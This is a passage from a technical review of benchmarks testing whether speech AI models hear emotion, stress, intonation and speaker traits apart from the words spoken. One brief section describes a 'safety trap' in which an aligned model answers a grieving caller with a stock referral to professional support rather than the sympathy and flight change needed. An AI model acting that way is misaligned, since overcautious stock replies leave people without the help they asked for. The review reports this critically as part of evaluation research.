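| Matching, audio + transcript | 6.7 | 26.5 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
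| Conflicting, audio | 10.0 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| Conflicting, audio + transcript | 10.0 | 39.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 42.6 |
| No words, audio | 12.5 | 32.6 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 15.7 |

The 6.7% random-guess figure for matching clips is probably too low, because guessing at random among ten or fewer options is right at least 10% of the time.

When the words are neutral, four of the five models score well above both baselines from the audio alone, so they pick up something from the voice. Adding the transcript changed the results, even though neutral words give no clue to the emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 34.9% to 41.7%. Gemini labelled many emotional clips "neutral" in both settings. People would not score 100% either, because listeners who hear only the voice in an acted clip often miss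 the emotion the actor intended.

When the words and voice convey the same emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 38.8% from the transcript alone and 37.6% from the audio alone. A conventional emotion test built from such clips cannot distinguish a model that uses the voice from one that uses only the words.

On sarcastic lines, the models do respectably against random guessing, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 42.6%, beats always choosing the most common answer, which scores 39.0%, by more than a fraction of a point. Its margin of error would be about five points, more than its lead, even if all 381 questions had counted towards that score. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled most of these clips "ridicule" or "frustration", whatever their correct label. The paper concludes that models detect the clash between words and tone but cannot identify the emotion behind it. This is plausible, since Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely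 chose those two labels from the transcript alone. But the transcript questions asked about the meaning of the words and the audio questions about the voice, and this difference in prompts may account for part of the change.

On clips without words, every model scores lower than it would by always giving the most common answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled nearly everything "neutral" except surprise. Because these clips have no text that could skew its answers, its 15.7% score must come from difficulty with the sounds themselves or a tendency to answer "neutral" when the emotion is unclear.

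### Two kinds of conflict between text and tone

Sarcastic lines are rare in ordinary corpora, so several teams have synthesised speech whose tone conflicts with its words. In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent situations in which a speaker's words do not match their feelings, such as perfunctory birthday wishes to someone the speaker dislikes. Gemini also labelled the true emotion and the one the words suggest. A text-to-speech system then produced the clips in 21 voices, and 12 experts discarded those whose tone was weak or ambiguous. The resulting benchmark, TWIN-SER, has 378 clips, 230 in Chinese and 148 in English. The words suggest a neutral emotion in 109 clips, but the intended tone is neutral in only 61. Existing emotion recognisers did far worse on these clips than on ordinary ones. *ACR-Net*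 (2026) introduces a similar synthetic benchmark, ASPIRE, with four types of conflict.

In these tests both signals are in the recording. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, instead used written prompts containing a claim about the speaker that the voice contradicted. Their 3,594 items cover emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm. The text-dominance rate, which is how often a model's answer followed the text, averaged 78% over all conflicting items and 86% when sarcasm items were excluded. The table shows the results for emotion, where random guessing would match the audio 12.5% of the time.

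| Model | Audio encoder | Correct from audio alone | Sided with the text in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audex (30 billion parameters) | Whisper family | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper family | 54.1% | 98.7% |
| DeSTA2.5 | Whisper family | 50.4% | 68.8% |
| SALMONN | Whisper family | 15.0% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Other | 13.5% | 93.1% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | Other | 9.9% | 78.3% |

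The last three models scored at most slightly above chance on audio alone, so they had little information from the audio to weigh against the text. Audex and Qwen2-Audio could name the emotion from audio more than half the time, yet they almost always followed a false written claim. Following the prompt can be reasonable, since a user's written statements are usually true. These rates overstate the problem for a voice agent that receives only speech. They matter more for agents that also receive written notes, such as a customer record that describes a caller as satisfied.

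### CP-Bench

Clips of a few seconds leave out the situation in which people speak. CP-Bench, which Wang and colleagues used to compare cascades with speech models, contains 479 long clips (30 to 60 seconds) and 468 short ones from YouTube videos. Its 2,747 questions cover the content alone, the voice alone (emotion, gender and number of speakers), or both.

Scores depended heavily on the question type. On direct questions about the voice in the long clips, GPT-4o scored 30.3 out of 100, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60.3 and MERaLiON, a speech model from Singapore, scored 60.8. The team traced GPT-4o's low score to a content filter on Microsoft's Azure service that blocks questions about a speaker's characteristics. Answers of "cannot decide" get zero points, so the score reflects the filter as well as the model's ability to interpret the voice. On the combined questions, which GPT-4o answered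 freely, it scored 67.5, ahead of Gemini at 61.8 and MERaLiON at 59.9.

On the short clips, a cascade scored highest of all systems on direct questions about emotion. The team also examined 33 high-scoring answers about gender from the stronger cascade. Eighteen of them relied on pronouns, names, stereotypes or a mixture of these. In the other 15, the system could not tell the speaker's gender, but five of those answers were right by luck, such as answering "no" when asked whether a woman was speaking.

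To check whether GPT-4o used the voice on the combined questions, the team took 27 that named an emotion and replaced it with a false one, for example changing "Why is the first speaker angry?" to "Why is the first speaker happy?" GPT-4o kept to the emotion in the recording in 17 cases and gave inconsistent or invented answers in the other 10. This is weaker evidence that it used the voice than it appears, because an angry speaker's words often contradict "happy" too. Testing a cascade on the same 27 questions would have shown how many can be answered from the transcript alone.

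Llama 3 70B scored each answer from 0 to 5, and five runs gave nearly the same averages. On 27 answers from MERaLiON, its scores correlated at 0.71 with those of three human raters. That is enough to rank systems whose scores are far apart, but it offers little support for distinctions of a few points.

### SpeechEQ

*SpeechEQ* (2026) tests models on multi-turn conversations rather than single clips. Its 2,265 dialogues cover 15 subscales, such as empathy and impulse control, from EQ-i 2.0, a questionnaire that measures emotional intelligence in people. Each model receives a Spoken EQ score based on the human tests.

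End-to-end models outperformed cascades, which suggests that some vocal information influences their answers. The benchmark's developers attribute the remaining weaknesses to three failures. A caller might say in a shaking voice that the funeral "went fine", and two turns later ask to change a flight.

The "modality shortcut" is the same as the lexical shortcut, in which the model relies on the word "fine" and ignores the shaking voice. The "safety trap" comes from alignment, the training that makes a model polite and harmless. An aligned model may respond with a cautious stock phrase, such as advice to seek professional support, when the caller needs sympathy and a new flight. "Contextual amnesia" means losing track of earlier turns, so the model may answer the flight question brightly, as if the caller had never mentioned the funeral.

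Only the modality shortcut concerns the use of the voice. A model could recognise the grief perfectly and still fail in the other two ways, so a low Spoken EQ score does not show that the model failed to recognise the emotion. Because EQ-i 2.0 describes differences between people, a model's result on impulse control, for example, is best read as a grade for its answers in those dialogues.

### Why models fall back on the words

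Researchers offer three explanations for the lexical shortcut, and the evidence supports them unevenly.

Peng and colleagues blame the audio encoder, arguing that Whisper and similar encoders favour meaning over tone because they learned to match sound to text. But Koduru and colleagues could still read the speaking style from Whisper's late layers with linear probes, so training for transcription does not remove the tone. A small neural network did no better, so the linear probes had probably recovered most of the style information in those layers. In the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues, the three models that recognised emotion best from audio alone all use Whisper-family encoders, which also suggests that these encoders keep the tone. These last two studies used acted speech, however, so their results may not hold for milder emotion.

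Banerjee and colleagues report that their probes recovered the speaker's gender perfectly from the middle of Qwen2-Audio's encoder onwards, and conclude that the model's failure is not one of perception. This is weak evidence about emotion, because gender is one of the easiest things to hear in a voice. Better evidence comes from the model's 54.1% accuracy from audio alone and from Koduru and colleagues' probes, whose seven styles included happy and sad.

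The language model is a more likely source of the problem, since it learned from text long before it received any audio. Koduru and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio gave the same tone label to all seven deliveries of a sentence for 30.5% of their sentences. For instance, it labelled a weather forecast "neutral" whether the speaker laughed, whispered or sounded sad. Yet the style could be read from the model's last layer. Qwen2.5-Omni has nearly the same encoder and also builds on a text-trained Qwen model, but it gave one label to all seven deliveries for only 0.6% of sentences. Learning from text first therefore does not by itself make a model ignore the voice.

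Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to speak, which rewards it for keeping track of how speech sounds. The comparison does not settle this, because the two models also have different adapters and different generations of language model. Chroma is trained to produce speech too, yet its raw figures were much closer to Qwen2-Audio's. The benefit does not hold in every setting either. In LISTEN, Qwen2.5-Omni lost two fifths of its accuracy on neutral sentences when it received the transcript along with the audio.

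Experiments that intervene inside a model give more direct evidence. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that, when the text and audio conflicted, the text influenced Qwen2-Audio's answer about 18 times as strongly as the audio. Making the audio signal five times stronger did not change how often the model followed the text, and it reduced accuracy on control items from 100% to 10%.

They then weakened the text's influence instead. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier parts of its input as it writes each word. Blocking attention from the final answer to the false claim changed nothing, because the model had already copied the claim's content into its representation of the question and the answer options. Blocking attention from every newly written word to the claim, in the middle layers only, had a large effect. When Qwen2-Audio described the speaker freely, the share of descriptions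 naming the false emotion fell from 100% to 37.5%, and the share naming the true one rose from 0 to 50%. Accuracy on items without a conflict rose from 76.7% to 90%, so the block had not simply damaged the model. The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 37.5% runs from 21% to 57%, but the experiment shows that information about the emotion was available to the language model and that the text had been overriding it.

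The same approach worked badly in multiple choice. Blocking every position after the claim raised the share of answers that matched the voice from 0% to 53.3%, but accuracy on control items fell from 100% to 36.7%. The listed options add positions that can carry information from the claim. Forced choice is the most common format in these benchmarks, and it may hide both a repair that works in conversation and some of what a model can detect in speech.

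The remaining explanation is training data. *ACR-Net* argues that audio models learn to rely on the words because words and tone agree in most of the speech they train on. On the LISTEN clips where the two match, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the transcript alone and only 1.4 points more with the audio added, so a model trained on such clips would gain little by using the voice. Words alone cannot identify the emotion when the same sentence is recorded with different emotions. Peng and colleagues included two corpora of such recordings, RAVDESS and ESD, in the 66 hours on which they trained their own system. It beat existing systems on conflicting clips, but it also processes acoustic and semantic information in separate streams before combining them, so its success cannot be credited to the data alone. A cleaner test would train the same model twice, once on speech in which words and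 tone agree and once on speech in which they often conflict.

Koduru and colleagues tried retraining only Qwen2-Audio's adapter, but this did not help. The normalised mutual information between the named tone and the sentence fell slightly, from 0.234 to 0.203. However, the value for the named tone and the style, already close to zero, also fell, from 0.006 to 0.004. They conclude that a linear adapter cannot separate style from content when the encoder mixes them. There may be a simpler reason, which is that the adapter was probably not where the model went wrong, since their probes detected the style just as well after the adapter as before it.

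### What newer models achieve

In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, Audex, which NVIDIA published in 2026, had the highest accuracy from audio alone, 60.9% with eight emotions to choose from. Although it is much larger than Qwen2-Audio, it followed the written claims just as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times, has the best result on LISTEN's neutral sentences, 41.7%.

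The ability of the leading voice models of December 2026 to recognise emotion is harder to judge, because LISTEN and CP-Bench are older than Phonic 1.1, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 4 Live, and the Artificial Analysis index that ranks these three does not measure emotion. Hume's Real World VoiceEQ, which includes 48,000 human ratings of speech-to-speech systems, covers more recent models. Hugging Face reports that it found no single best system, with different models strongest in emotional understanding, technical accuracy and expressiveness. A high general voice ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will notice that a caller who says "fine" is close to tears.

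## Recognising stress, pace and intonation

A caller who is close to tears usually sounds upset for the whole sentence, but stress falls on a single word, and moving it can change what the sentence means. If a caller tells an airline's voice agent, "I didn't ask you to cancel my flight," stressing "cancel" suggests that they asked for some other change to the flight.

| Stressed word | What the caller implies | What a good agent does next |
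|---|---|---|
| I | Someone else asked | Finds out who made the request |
| didn't | The agent is wrong about what happened | Restores the booking |
| ask | I only mentioned the idea | Restores the booking and apologises for the misunderstanding |
| you | I asked someone else, such as my travel agent | Checks whether two people acted on the request |
| cancel | I wanted some other change | Asks which change |
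| my | I meant another passenger's flight | Asks whose |
| flight | I meant something else, such as the hotel | Asks what to cancel |

The caller leaves half of the thought unsaid, so all seven versions have the same transcript. In a real call, earlier turns may make the meaning clear. Benchmarks usually play the sentence on its own, so that the meaning can be judged only from the voice.

Sentence stress is emphasis on a word, while word stress is emphasis on a syllable, such as the first in "cancel". *A Novel Sentence Stress Detection Framework Leveraging Auxiliary Word-Stress Modeling* (2026) presents a stress detector for language learners and treats the two as separate tasks. The benchmarks below test sentence stress.

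### Why one word is harder to hear than a whisper

No fixed pitch, loudness or length marks a word as stressed. A listener has to compare each word with its neighbours and with how people usually say it. "My", for example, is normally short and weak, so it stands out if a speaker makes it as long and loud as an ordinary "flight".

A model can detect a whisper from any slice of a recording, because the pitch is missing throughout, but to detect stress it has to compare one part with another. Koduru and colleagues trained probes to detect speaking style from a model's internal values, averaged over the whole clip, and the probes did well. The same averaging would hide most of the evidence about stress, since "*I* didn't ask" and "I didn't *ask*" can have similar average pitch and loudness. To recognise stress, a model also has to match the prominent stretch of sound to the right word.

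Qwen2.5-Omni recognised the style of nearly all the whispered clips and 85% of the laughing ones, but only 4% of those in which the speaker sounded confused. Confusion probably depends more on hesitation and pitch movement than whispering or laughter does, though the keyword scoring may explain some of the misses.

Models are also poor at following changes in pitch. *PitchBench* (2026) tested general pitch hearing in five recent audio models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best scores were 91.6% for identifying a single pitch and 15.6% for recognising a contour of discrete steps. Conventional pitch-tracking software scored about 60% on the contours. Listeners to speech need relative pitch rather than exact notes, so these scores do not directly predict errors on sentences.

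### How much stress the words predict

Many words are nearly always stressed or nearly always unstressed, so a system can guess well without hearing anything. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) measured this on audiobooks. Software scored each word from its pitch, energy and duration, and fixed cut-offs turned the scores into labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for prominent against non-prominent words and then with "very prominent" as a third class.

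| System | What it uses | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for every word | Nothing | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| Each word's usual label in the training data | Single words | 80.7 | 62.0 |
| Best text model | Whole sentence | 83.3 | 68.8 |
| Simple classifier | Word lengths, pauses and position | 83.2 | 65.0 |
| Classifier on Whisper's encoder | Recording | 91.0 | 84.7 |
| The labelling software, run again | Recording | 94.9 | 91.4 |

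A system that only stores how each word is usually stressed, such as "the" weakly and "flight" strongly, labels four words in five correctly. Larger text models hardly improved on smaller ones and made many of the same mistakes, which suggests that the text does not contain the rest of the information needed to predict stress. When two people read the same passage, their stress matched on only 77.0% of words with two classes of stress and 63.8% with three.

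Qwen2-Audio, asked directly, scored 39.2% on the three-class task with the recording and 43.1% without it. Both scores are below the 48.0% from giving every word the same label. Software made the labels, so the scores reflect acoustic prominence, which may differ from what a listener would call emphasis. They still show that ordinary read speech is a weak test of whether a model uses the audio, because the usual way of reading a sentence often matches the correct labels.

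### StressTest

*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) introduced a benchmark of sentences with no single usual reading. Fluent English speakers wrote sentences whose meaning depends on the stress, and at least one other person had to agree with each interpretation. A professional actor then recorded each sentence once for each meaning, giving 218 clips of 101 sentences, 85 with two meanings and 16 with three. In 170 of the clips, only one word is stressed.

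The detection task gives the model the recording and its transcript and asks which words the speaker stressed. The score combines precision, the share of the named words that were stressed, and recall, the share of the stressed words that the model named:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the reasoning task, the model receives the recording and two interpretations and must choose the one the speaker means. A system given only the words should score about 50%. Yosha and colleagues also repeated this task after telling the models which words were stressed. A model that does badly without this information but well with it can reason about stress but does not detect it reliably.

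| Listener or model | Detection: precision | Detection: recall | Detection: F1 | Meaning, from the recording | Meaning, with transcript and stressed words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – | 92.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9 | 74.9 | 48.5 | 77.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o audio | 32.4 | 79.7 | 46.1 | 68.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 34.2 | 71.2 | 46.2 | 64.6% | 84.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.3 | 72.6 | 38.7 | 56.8% | 66.0% |
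| Qwen2-Audio | 22.9 | 59.7 | 33.1 | 53.2% | 60.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 20.7 | 36.5 | 26.5 | 52.2% | 55.5% |

The human figure comes from 100 of the clips, each judged by three people, and their majority vote was right 96.0% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's main difficulty is detecting which words are stressed. When given the stressed words, it was almost always right, and it did better than individual listeners working from the sound. Phi-4-multimodal barely improved with the same help, so better stress detection alone would not be enough. With 218 clips, scores up to about 57% are hard to tell from guessing, and the last three models are in that range.

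The detection scores are weaker than they look. The sentences average about seven words, of which about 1.2 are stressed, so a system that marked every word as stressed would have about 18% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 30. Qwen2-Audio scores barely above that, and Phi-4-multimodal scores below it. Gemini marked about two words as stressed for every word that was. It could still choose the right meaning fairly often, probably because the two interpretations point to a few candidate words, so it only has to judge which of those stands out.

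A cascade can do well if one of its components detects stress. Yosha and colleagues connected WhiStress, a recogniser that marks stressed words in its transcript, to GPT-4o. The system chose the right meaning for 83.4% of clips, more than any end-to-end model in the comparison. The comparison includes no model newer than Qwen3-Omni, so it does not show how well Gemini 4 Live or GPT-Live-1 would do.

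### Training a model to hear stress

The same team built training data from synthetic speech. GPT-4o wrote sentences with two meanings, and a text-to-speech system read them with asterisks around the words to stress. The system often stressed the wrong word or none, and only 1,311 of 4,400 clips passed a check by WhiStress. In a small listening test, people chose the intended meaning 83% of the time for clips that passed and 63% for clips that failed.

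Retraining Qwen2-Audio on these clips, which produced the model StresSLM, raised its accuracy on the reasoning task from 53.2% to 86.2% and its detection score from 33.1 to 86.9. Reasoning accuracy still reached 78.4% in a related experiment that left the speech encoder unchanged, so most of the information about stress was already in the encoder's output, as Koduru and colleagues found for speaking style.

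StresSLM also scored 87.6% on StressPresso, a set of 202 neutral clips by four Expresso speakers, compared with 89.6% for people, so it learned more than the actor's habits. But on the wider range of Expresso recordings, its stress detection score was 59.1, below WhiStress at 68.9. Both reasoning tests consist of sentences chosen because stress changes their meaning. How often the model would falsely detect emphasis in an ordinary call remains untested.

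### EmphAssess and emphasis in translation

Earlier, *EmphAssess* (de Seyssel, D'Avirro et al., 2023) tested whether systems preserve emphasis in speech-to-speech translation and in resynthesis, where a system encodes a recording and reproduces it. Its test set has 913 combinations of sentence and stressed word, spoken by four synthetic voices. Each sentence appears with at least two different stresses.

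Scoring starts with a speech recogniser, which transcribes the output and marks where each word begins and ends. A classifier called EmphaClass then labels each 20-millisecond slice of sound as emphasised or not, and a word counts as emphasised if more than half of its slices are. Another program matches the words of the output to those of the input. If the input stresses "stole", the Spanish word for "stole" should be stressed in the translation. The F1 score compares the words that should be emphasised with those that are.

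De Seyssel and colleagues scored the original clips as if they were outputs to find the highest score the procedure could give, which was 89%. GSLM, which compresses speech into a sequence of units drawn from a set of 100, scored 42% when it resynthesised the clips. A version that also receives pitch and duration scored 88%. SeamlessM4T, a translation model, scored 18% when it produced English and 14% when it produced Spanish.

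The last two figures are hard to compare because the ceiling for Spanish was only 58%. As a share of each language's ceiling, SeamlessM4T did slightly better in Spanish (24%) than in English (20%). The team suspected that the low Spanish ceiling came from its synthetic Spanish voices, which did not emphasise words clearly, and from a weaker Spanish classifier.

EmphaClass may also detect emphasis that people miss. When expert listeners marked the emphasised words in a sample of the English clips, 86% of their marks were correct, but they found only half of the words meant to be emphasised. A system can therefore score close to the ceiling partly by preserving cues that few listeners notice.

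*StressTransfer* (Chen, Song and Nakamura, 2025) later translated the StressTest sentences into Chinese and checked whether the emphasis stayed on the right word. When systems could mark the emphasis in written Chinese, a GPT-4.1 judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro correct on 68.4% of sentences and GPT-4o on 47.4%. When four people judged spoken Chinese, Gemini with a text-to-speech system scored 45.0%. The paper's own system, trained on emphasis-marked translations, scored 46.0% on speech, a lead too small to mean much with only 218 clips. The drop from text to speech may come partly from the change of judges, but it also suggests that speaking the emphasis adds errors.

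### Rising and falling pitch

"You're cancelling my flight" is a statement if the pitch falls at the end and a question if it rises. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, played 430 recordings of this kind from the IViE corpus to four audio models and asked whether each was a question or a statement. They also gave the models the transcript alone, and the transcript with a written note on the intonation. They then calculated how much of the benefit of the note the models got from the audio:

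recovery = (audio − transcript alone) / (transcript with note − transcript alone)

If a model recognises 10% of the questions from the transcript, 90% with the note and 38% from the recording, its recovery is (38 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 35%. Qwen2.5-Omni recovered 36%, Phi-4-multimodal 31%, Audio Flamingo 3 30% and DeSTA2.5 0%. DeSTA2.5 called every recording a statement unless the note indicated otherwise.

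Peng and Nuchged conclude that the models represent the intonation but fail to use it. The evidence is strongest for DeSTA2.5, whose late internal values separated questions from statements perfectly. In the other three models, a simple classifier extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 of the 1 bit of information needed to determine the answer, with wide margins of error, so their low scores may partly reflect a weak internal signal. Pushing the internal values towards one answer could make a model give that answer, but a push strong enough to correct every missed case also made some correct answers of the opposite kind wrong.

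Speech tokens can also lose parts of a phrase's intonation. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026) examined Mimi, a program that compresses speech into tokens. Mimi's internal values distinguished rising from falling pitch very accurately, but they were less accurate for pitch accents, the pitch movements that highlight words. They also separated five groups of English phrase endings less clearly than people do.

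In tonal languages such as Vietnamese and Chinese, pitch also distinguishes one word from another, so a model has to separate the tone of a word from any emphasis on it. The evidence on whether models can do this is indirect. De Seyssel and colleagues found that a version of EmphaClass trained on Spanish worked well on Vietnamese, and better than one trained on English. That suggests some cues to emphasis carry over between languages, but it does not show that a spoken language model can tell a question from a statement in Vietnamese without mistaking the words.

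### Pauses and pace

A pause can show how words are grouped. In "Send it to Anna and Ben or Carla", a pause after "Ben" suggests that Carla alone is the alternative, while a pause after "Anna" suggests that Anna gets it in either case. Among the tests that de Seyssel and Dhekane review, ProsAudit checks whether a model registers such phrase boundaries. Full-Duplex-Bench tests live conversation, including whether a system waits when a speaker pauses briefly and whether it handles interruptions. A model could wait through a pause and still misread the grouping.

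Pace is easier to measure because software can calculate it from a transcript with timestamps. A speaker who says 24 words in 8 seconds, for example, speaks 3 words per second. Judging whether that is fast for this speaker is harder because it requires a sample of their normal speech. Giving a whole clip a rough pace label is similar to recognising whispering, while finding where the speaker slowed down is similar to recognising stress. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists StepEval-Audio-Paralinguistic, an existing benchmark whose 11 dimensions include rhythm and speaking rate.

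### Describing a voice in words

In StyleInstructCaps, a benchmark that Chandra and colleagues published in October 2026, models describe speech instead of choosing a label. The tester can instruct them to describe the speaker's own vocal character, the situation, the emotion, the stress and pausing, or the impression on a listener, or to give an overall summary. The recordings stay the same across instructions, so a model should produce six different captions for the same clip.

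The main test uses 434 clips. Three language models, which never hear the recordings, judge each overall summary against a written record of the clip that gives the speaker's gender and accent, the general pitch and pace, the background noise and the emotion. They rate how well the summary matches the record and how much it contains that the record does not support. One of the judges also decides whether captions for all six aspects follow their instructions.

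| Captions from | Match with record (1–10) | Unsupported claims (0–10, lower is better) | Followed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own references | 9.86 | 0.22 | 71.3% |
| SALMONN, retrained on all six caption types | 7.35 | 4.04 | 75.0% |
| MOSS-Audio | 6.32 | 5.50 | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.75 | 3.86 | 74.0% |
| SALMONN | 4.68 | 4.66 | 58.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 3.88 | 6.43 | 62.4% |
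| MERaLiON | 3.62 | 1.26 | 27.7% |

Audio Flamingo 3 followed instructions more often than the original SALMONN but described the speech less accurately. MERaLiON made few unsupported claims but matched the record poorly, so a low count of unsupported claims does not by itself show that a model perceives speech well. The retrained SALMONN lost its advantage over the original on recordings from a new source, scoring 6.30 against 6.28. The instruction score also has a problem, because the reference captions passed less often than MOSS-Audio's.

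To check the judges, Chandra and colleagues had 13 people listen to 100 clips and choose the better of two captions for each. The majority agreed with the judges on 85.9% of the pairs that the judges did not tie. Agreement was 73.3% on pairs with nearly equal scores, but there were only 15 of these. The judges are therefore useful for telling good captions from bad ones, as long as the difference appears in the record.

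The record does not list stressed words or pause lengths, so the language model that wrote the reference captions had to infer both from the transcript. One reference describes "deliberate pauses" in a clip whose record does not mention any. The judges also treat descriptions of prosody leniently if they do not contradict the record, so a model can invent a plausible pause without losing points. Clips with known stress, such as those in StressTest, would let a judge check a caption's description of stress too.

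## Speaker traits: recognising age, gender and accent, and when to act on them

Stress and intonation change from one sentence to the next, but a speaker's age, gender and accent stay the same throughout a conversation. Checking whether a model recognises these traits is fairly easy. Deciding what the model should do with them is harder, and two benchmarks can score the same reply in opposite ways.

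### What a voice reveals, and how reliably

Adult gender is the easiest trait to recognise, and people identify it almost perfectly from the voice alone. Men's vocal folds are longer and thicker than women's and usually vibrate about 120 times per second, compared with about 200 for women. Young children's voices are higher than both. Boys and girls sound much alike until puberty, so their gender is harder to recognise. The voice changes slowly during adult life, and people who hear only a voice typically misjudge an adult's age by around ten years.

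In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on synthetic voices and listed the possible answers in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the groups. Guessing would score 50 on gender and at most 50 on age.

| Model | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 84.4 | 93.0 |
| MOSS-Audio | 75.7 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.1 | 89.5 |
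| Audio Flamingo Next | 64.4 | 95.1 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 61.8 | 86.3 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 53.7 | 97.3 |
| Voxtral | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.0 | 91.2 |

Some models recognise one age group far better than others, which the averages don't show. Voxtral recognised 92.2% of adults but only 14.4% of children, so it called nearly everyone an adult. Audio Flamingo 3 did not recognise any elderly speakers.

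The pattern for gender also holds in tests that include human recordings. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, report 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.5% for Voxtral and 36% for Llama-Omni. Small specialised classifiers do better than many general models. *MERaLiON-GR* (2026) presents one that reached 100% on an English test set and beat a general audio model on every dataset. Giving the general model the classifier's label along with the audio raised the general model's accuracy on every dataset.

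Age is much harder in real speech. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) asked models for the age of speakers in Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and accepted answers within five years of the true age. The best model, from the Qwen family, was right for 43.8% of speakers overall, but for 77.5% of those aged 18 to 29 and only 3.3% of those over 50. Gemini answered "35" for almost half the clips, which counted as correct for anyone in their thirties. It scored 90% on that group, 25% on the youngest and zero on the over-50s. On English clips from the same collection, thirteen models in *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) had macro-F1 scores between 9.9 and 43.3 out of 100 for age.

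Transcripts reveal little about a speaker's age. *SPARC* (2026) gave systems pairs of transcripts and asked whether the speakers belonged to the same age group. The best systems had an equal error rate of about 44%, where chance is 50%. This is the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. On accent, text-comparison software performed at chance when the speakers discussed different topics, but large language models did better, so a transcript can contain clues to where a speaker comes from.

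Models barely recognise accents from audio. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to choose among six English accents. They were right 19.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing, and answered "Mainstream US English" for 171 of 180 recordings. No model identified a Chinese, Eastern European or Latin American accent. Qwen3-Omni did best at 25%, but on only 60 recordings, which is too few to rule out luck. The same model identified gender correctly in 98.3% of cases.

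Accent labels are only approximate. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) uses the speaker's nationality as the label, which will be wrong for many people who grew up abroad. The paper mainly tests speaker identity, by giving a model two recordings and asking whether the same person is speaking. *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (2025) uses equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so guessing scores 50%. It also selects difficult pairs. Two recordings of one person may be more than ten years apart, and two different speakers may share a gender, so comparing apparent age or gender is not enough to pass.

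### Should the voice change the answer?

A benchmark that rewards a model simply for answering different voices differently rewards stereotyping as well as useful adaptation. If a child asks a voice assistant how to buy shares, many people would want it to notice the child's voice and mention that children need an adult to open an account. But if the assistant recommends leggings to a woman who asks what to wear to the gym, and shorts to a man who asks in the same words, it is adapting to the voice based on a stereotype.

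| Request | Voice | Mistake, if the model should adapt | Mistake, if the model should treat voices equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I buy shares? | Child | Giving the instructions meant for adults | Giving a warning that an adult would not get |
| What should I wear to the gym? | Woman | Giving general advice | Choosing clothes by apparent gender |
| Should I take iron, just in case? | Man | Not mentioning that men seldom need it | Assuming the caller's sex from the voice |
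| How do muscles grow? | Elderly person | Using an ordinary explanation | Simplifying because the caller sounds old |

Existing benchmarks disagree in this way. Ambilduke and colleagues point out that ParaS2S rewards replies tailored to the speaker's gender even when nobody has asked for this, and that SD-Eval rewards a model for mimicking the speaker's accent. Tests of bias would penalise the same behaviour. Ambilduke and colleagues' rule is that a model should adapt to age or gender only when the user asks it to.

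The rule is clear, but it doesn't suit the child with the shares, since children don't ask for an answer suited to a child. Ambilduke and colleagues seem to have had the same problem. They removed children from their test of stereotyping because many of the "stereotypes" about them, such as enjoying a playground, looked more like sensible adaptation than harm.

The best argument for adapting to a speaker's traits without being asked is safety. If a system fails to recognise a child, it may give advice or content that is unsuitable for a child, and the child will not correct the mistake. Usefulness is a weaker argument, because an adult who wants advice for men or for women can say so. There are also arguments against adapting. Group averages are a poor guide to what one caller wants, and people cannot easily disguise their voices. In a survey of 1,000 people in the United States by Holtermann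 and colleagues, 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (42.8%) than among daily users (8.3%).

Recognition errors matter as well, especially for rare groups. In tests by Ambilduke and colleagues, Qwen3-Omni recognised 99% of children and 75.5% of adults. Suppose 2% of a broker's callers are children and its agent is equally accurate. Out of 1,000 callers, it would classify all 20 children and about 240 of the 980 adults as children. More than nine in ten of those 260 or so callers would be adults, so an agent that refused to help them would mostly turn away legitimate customers. The agent could instead ask the caller's age, which takes an adult a few seconds. It could also tell every caller about the age limit, which protects the child and treats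 everyone alike, though it would score lower on a benchmark that requires different answers for children and adults.

### Recognising a trait without using it properly

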